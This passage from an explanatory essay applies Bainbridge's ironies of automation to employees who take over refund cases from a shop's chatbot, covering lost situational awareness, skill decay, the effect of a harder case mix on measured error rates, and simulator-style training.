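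The chatbot also has to pause completely. If it stops typing while a refund it started is still processing, the refund may go through before the employee has finished reading, so reading slowly becomes risky again. A shop can remove this risk by finishing or cancelling every pending action before the handoff. Car makers have much less freedom, because even stopping in the lane can cause a crash.

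Like drivers, people who take over from AI agents seem to lose awareness of the situation, but they mostly don't face such extreme time pressure. Louder alerts and faster responses, which matter in a car, are therefore less useful here than stopping the agent before an irreversible step, giving people time to understand the case, and judging them on what they do after the first reply.

### Employees who get only the hard cases

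People who supervise automation may also become worse at doing the work themselves. Bainbridge gave two reasons. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one when they have to take over. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they acquire much of it only by acting and seeing the result.

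She suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that the next generation of operators would not have. A shop that uses a chatbot for refunds may now be in a similar position. Its senior employees processed thousands of refunds before the chatbot arrived, but someone hired this year might see only those that have already gone wrong.

The comparison needs care because a self-driving car gives the driver less practice at everything, while a chatbot that takes the easy requests reduces employees' routine practice but leaves them the hard cases. Suppose a shop receives 100 requests, ten of them hard, and the chatbot resolves 80 of the easy ones. Employees still get all ten hard cases, and if the shop then cuts staff, each remaining employee gets more of them than before.

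Skill at hard cases could therefore improve, but the routine knowledge behind it may suffer. An employee who hasn't seen a normal refund for months may not recognise an abnormal one, or may forget how long a payment usually takes to arrive. Employees also lose the rest that easy cases used to provide between hard ones.

Managers could easily mistake the effect of the new mix of cases for a loss of skill. If employees make mistakes in 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, they get 3.8 of the original 90 easy and 10 hard cases wrong. Once the chatbot handles 80 of the easy cases, employees are left with ten easy and ten hard ones and get 2.2 of those 20 wrong. Their error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%, even though they are as accurate as before on each type of case.

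A fair study of skill loss could randomly assign some employees to receive only handoffs and others to receive a mixture of handoffs and routine cases, then give everyone the same set of hard cases a few months later, without a chatbot. If the handoff-only group did worse, lost routine practice would be a likely cause. New recruits and experienced employees should be in separate groups, because forgetting a skill and never learning it are different problems.

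Simkute and colleagues describe a related pattern they call task-complexity polarization, in which automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. In one study of government offices, decision software took over the easy assignments and left the difficult ones to staff, whose work became harder and more fragmented. They also cite evidence that generative AI helps most when less skilled customer-service agents use it for entry-level tasks. Chatbots now tend to finish those tasks by themselves, so the people who receive their handoffs may get the least help from AI on the tasks where they need it most.

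Inexperience can make this worse. In studies reviewed by Simkute and colleagues, novices were especially likely to skim AI-generated code, and some moved from one suggestion to the next without a plan. Similarly, a new support worker who has never handled a routine refund is poorly placed to judge a chatbot's account of a difficult one.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The first idea is much easier for a shop than for a chemical plant. The shop could send each employee ten routine chats a week that the chatbot would normally handle, and the customers would still get their refunds. At $6 of working time per decision, as in the earlier cost model, this would cost $60 per employee each week.

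For the second, the shop could replay old cases with known outcomes, starting from the handoff. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. For refunds, that might mean first checking whether money has moved, regardless of the error message. Written procedures alone wouldn't be enough, since they can't cover every case and operators have to fill the gaps.

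She also thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because people would rarely have to step in. For a shop, that spending becomes harder to defend as the chatbot improves, because an employee who takes over one refund a month spends almost no time on it, and their few mistakes may not appear in any monthly report.
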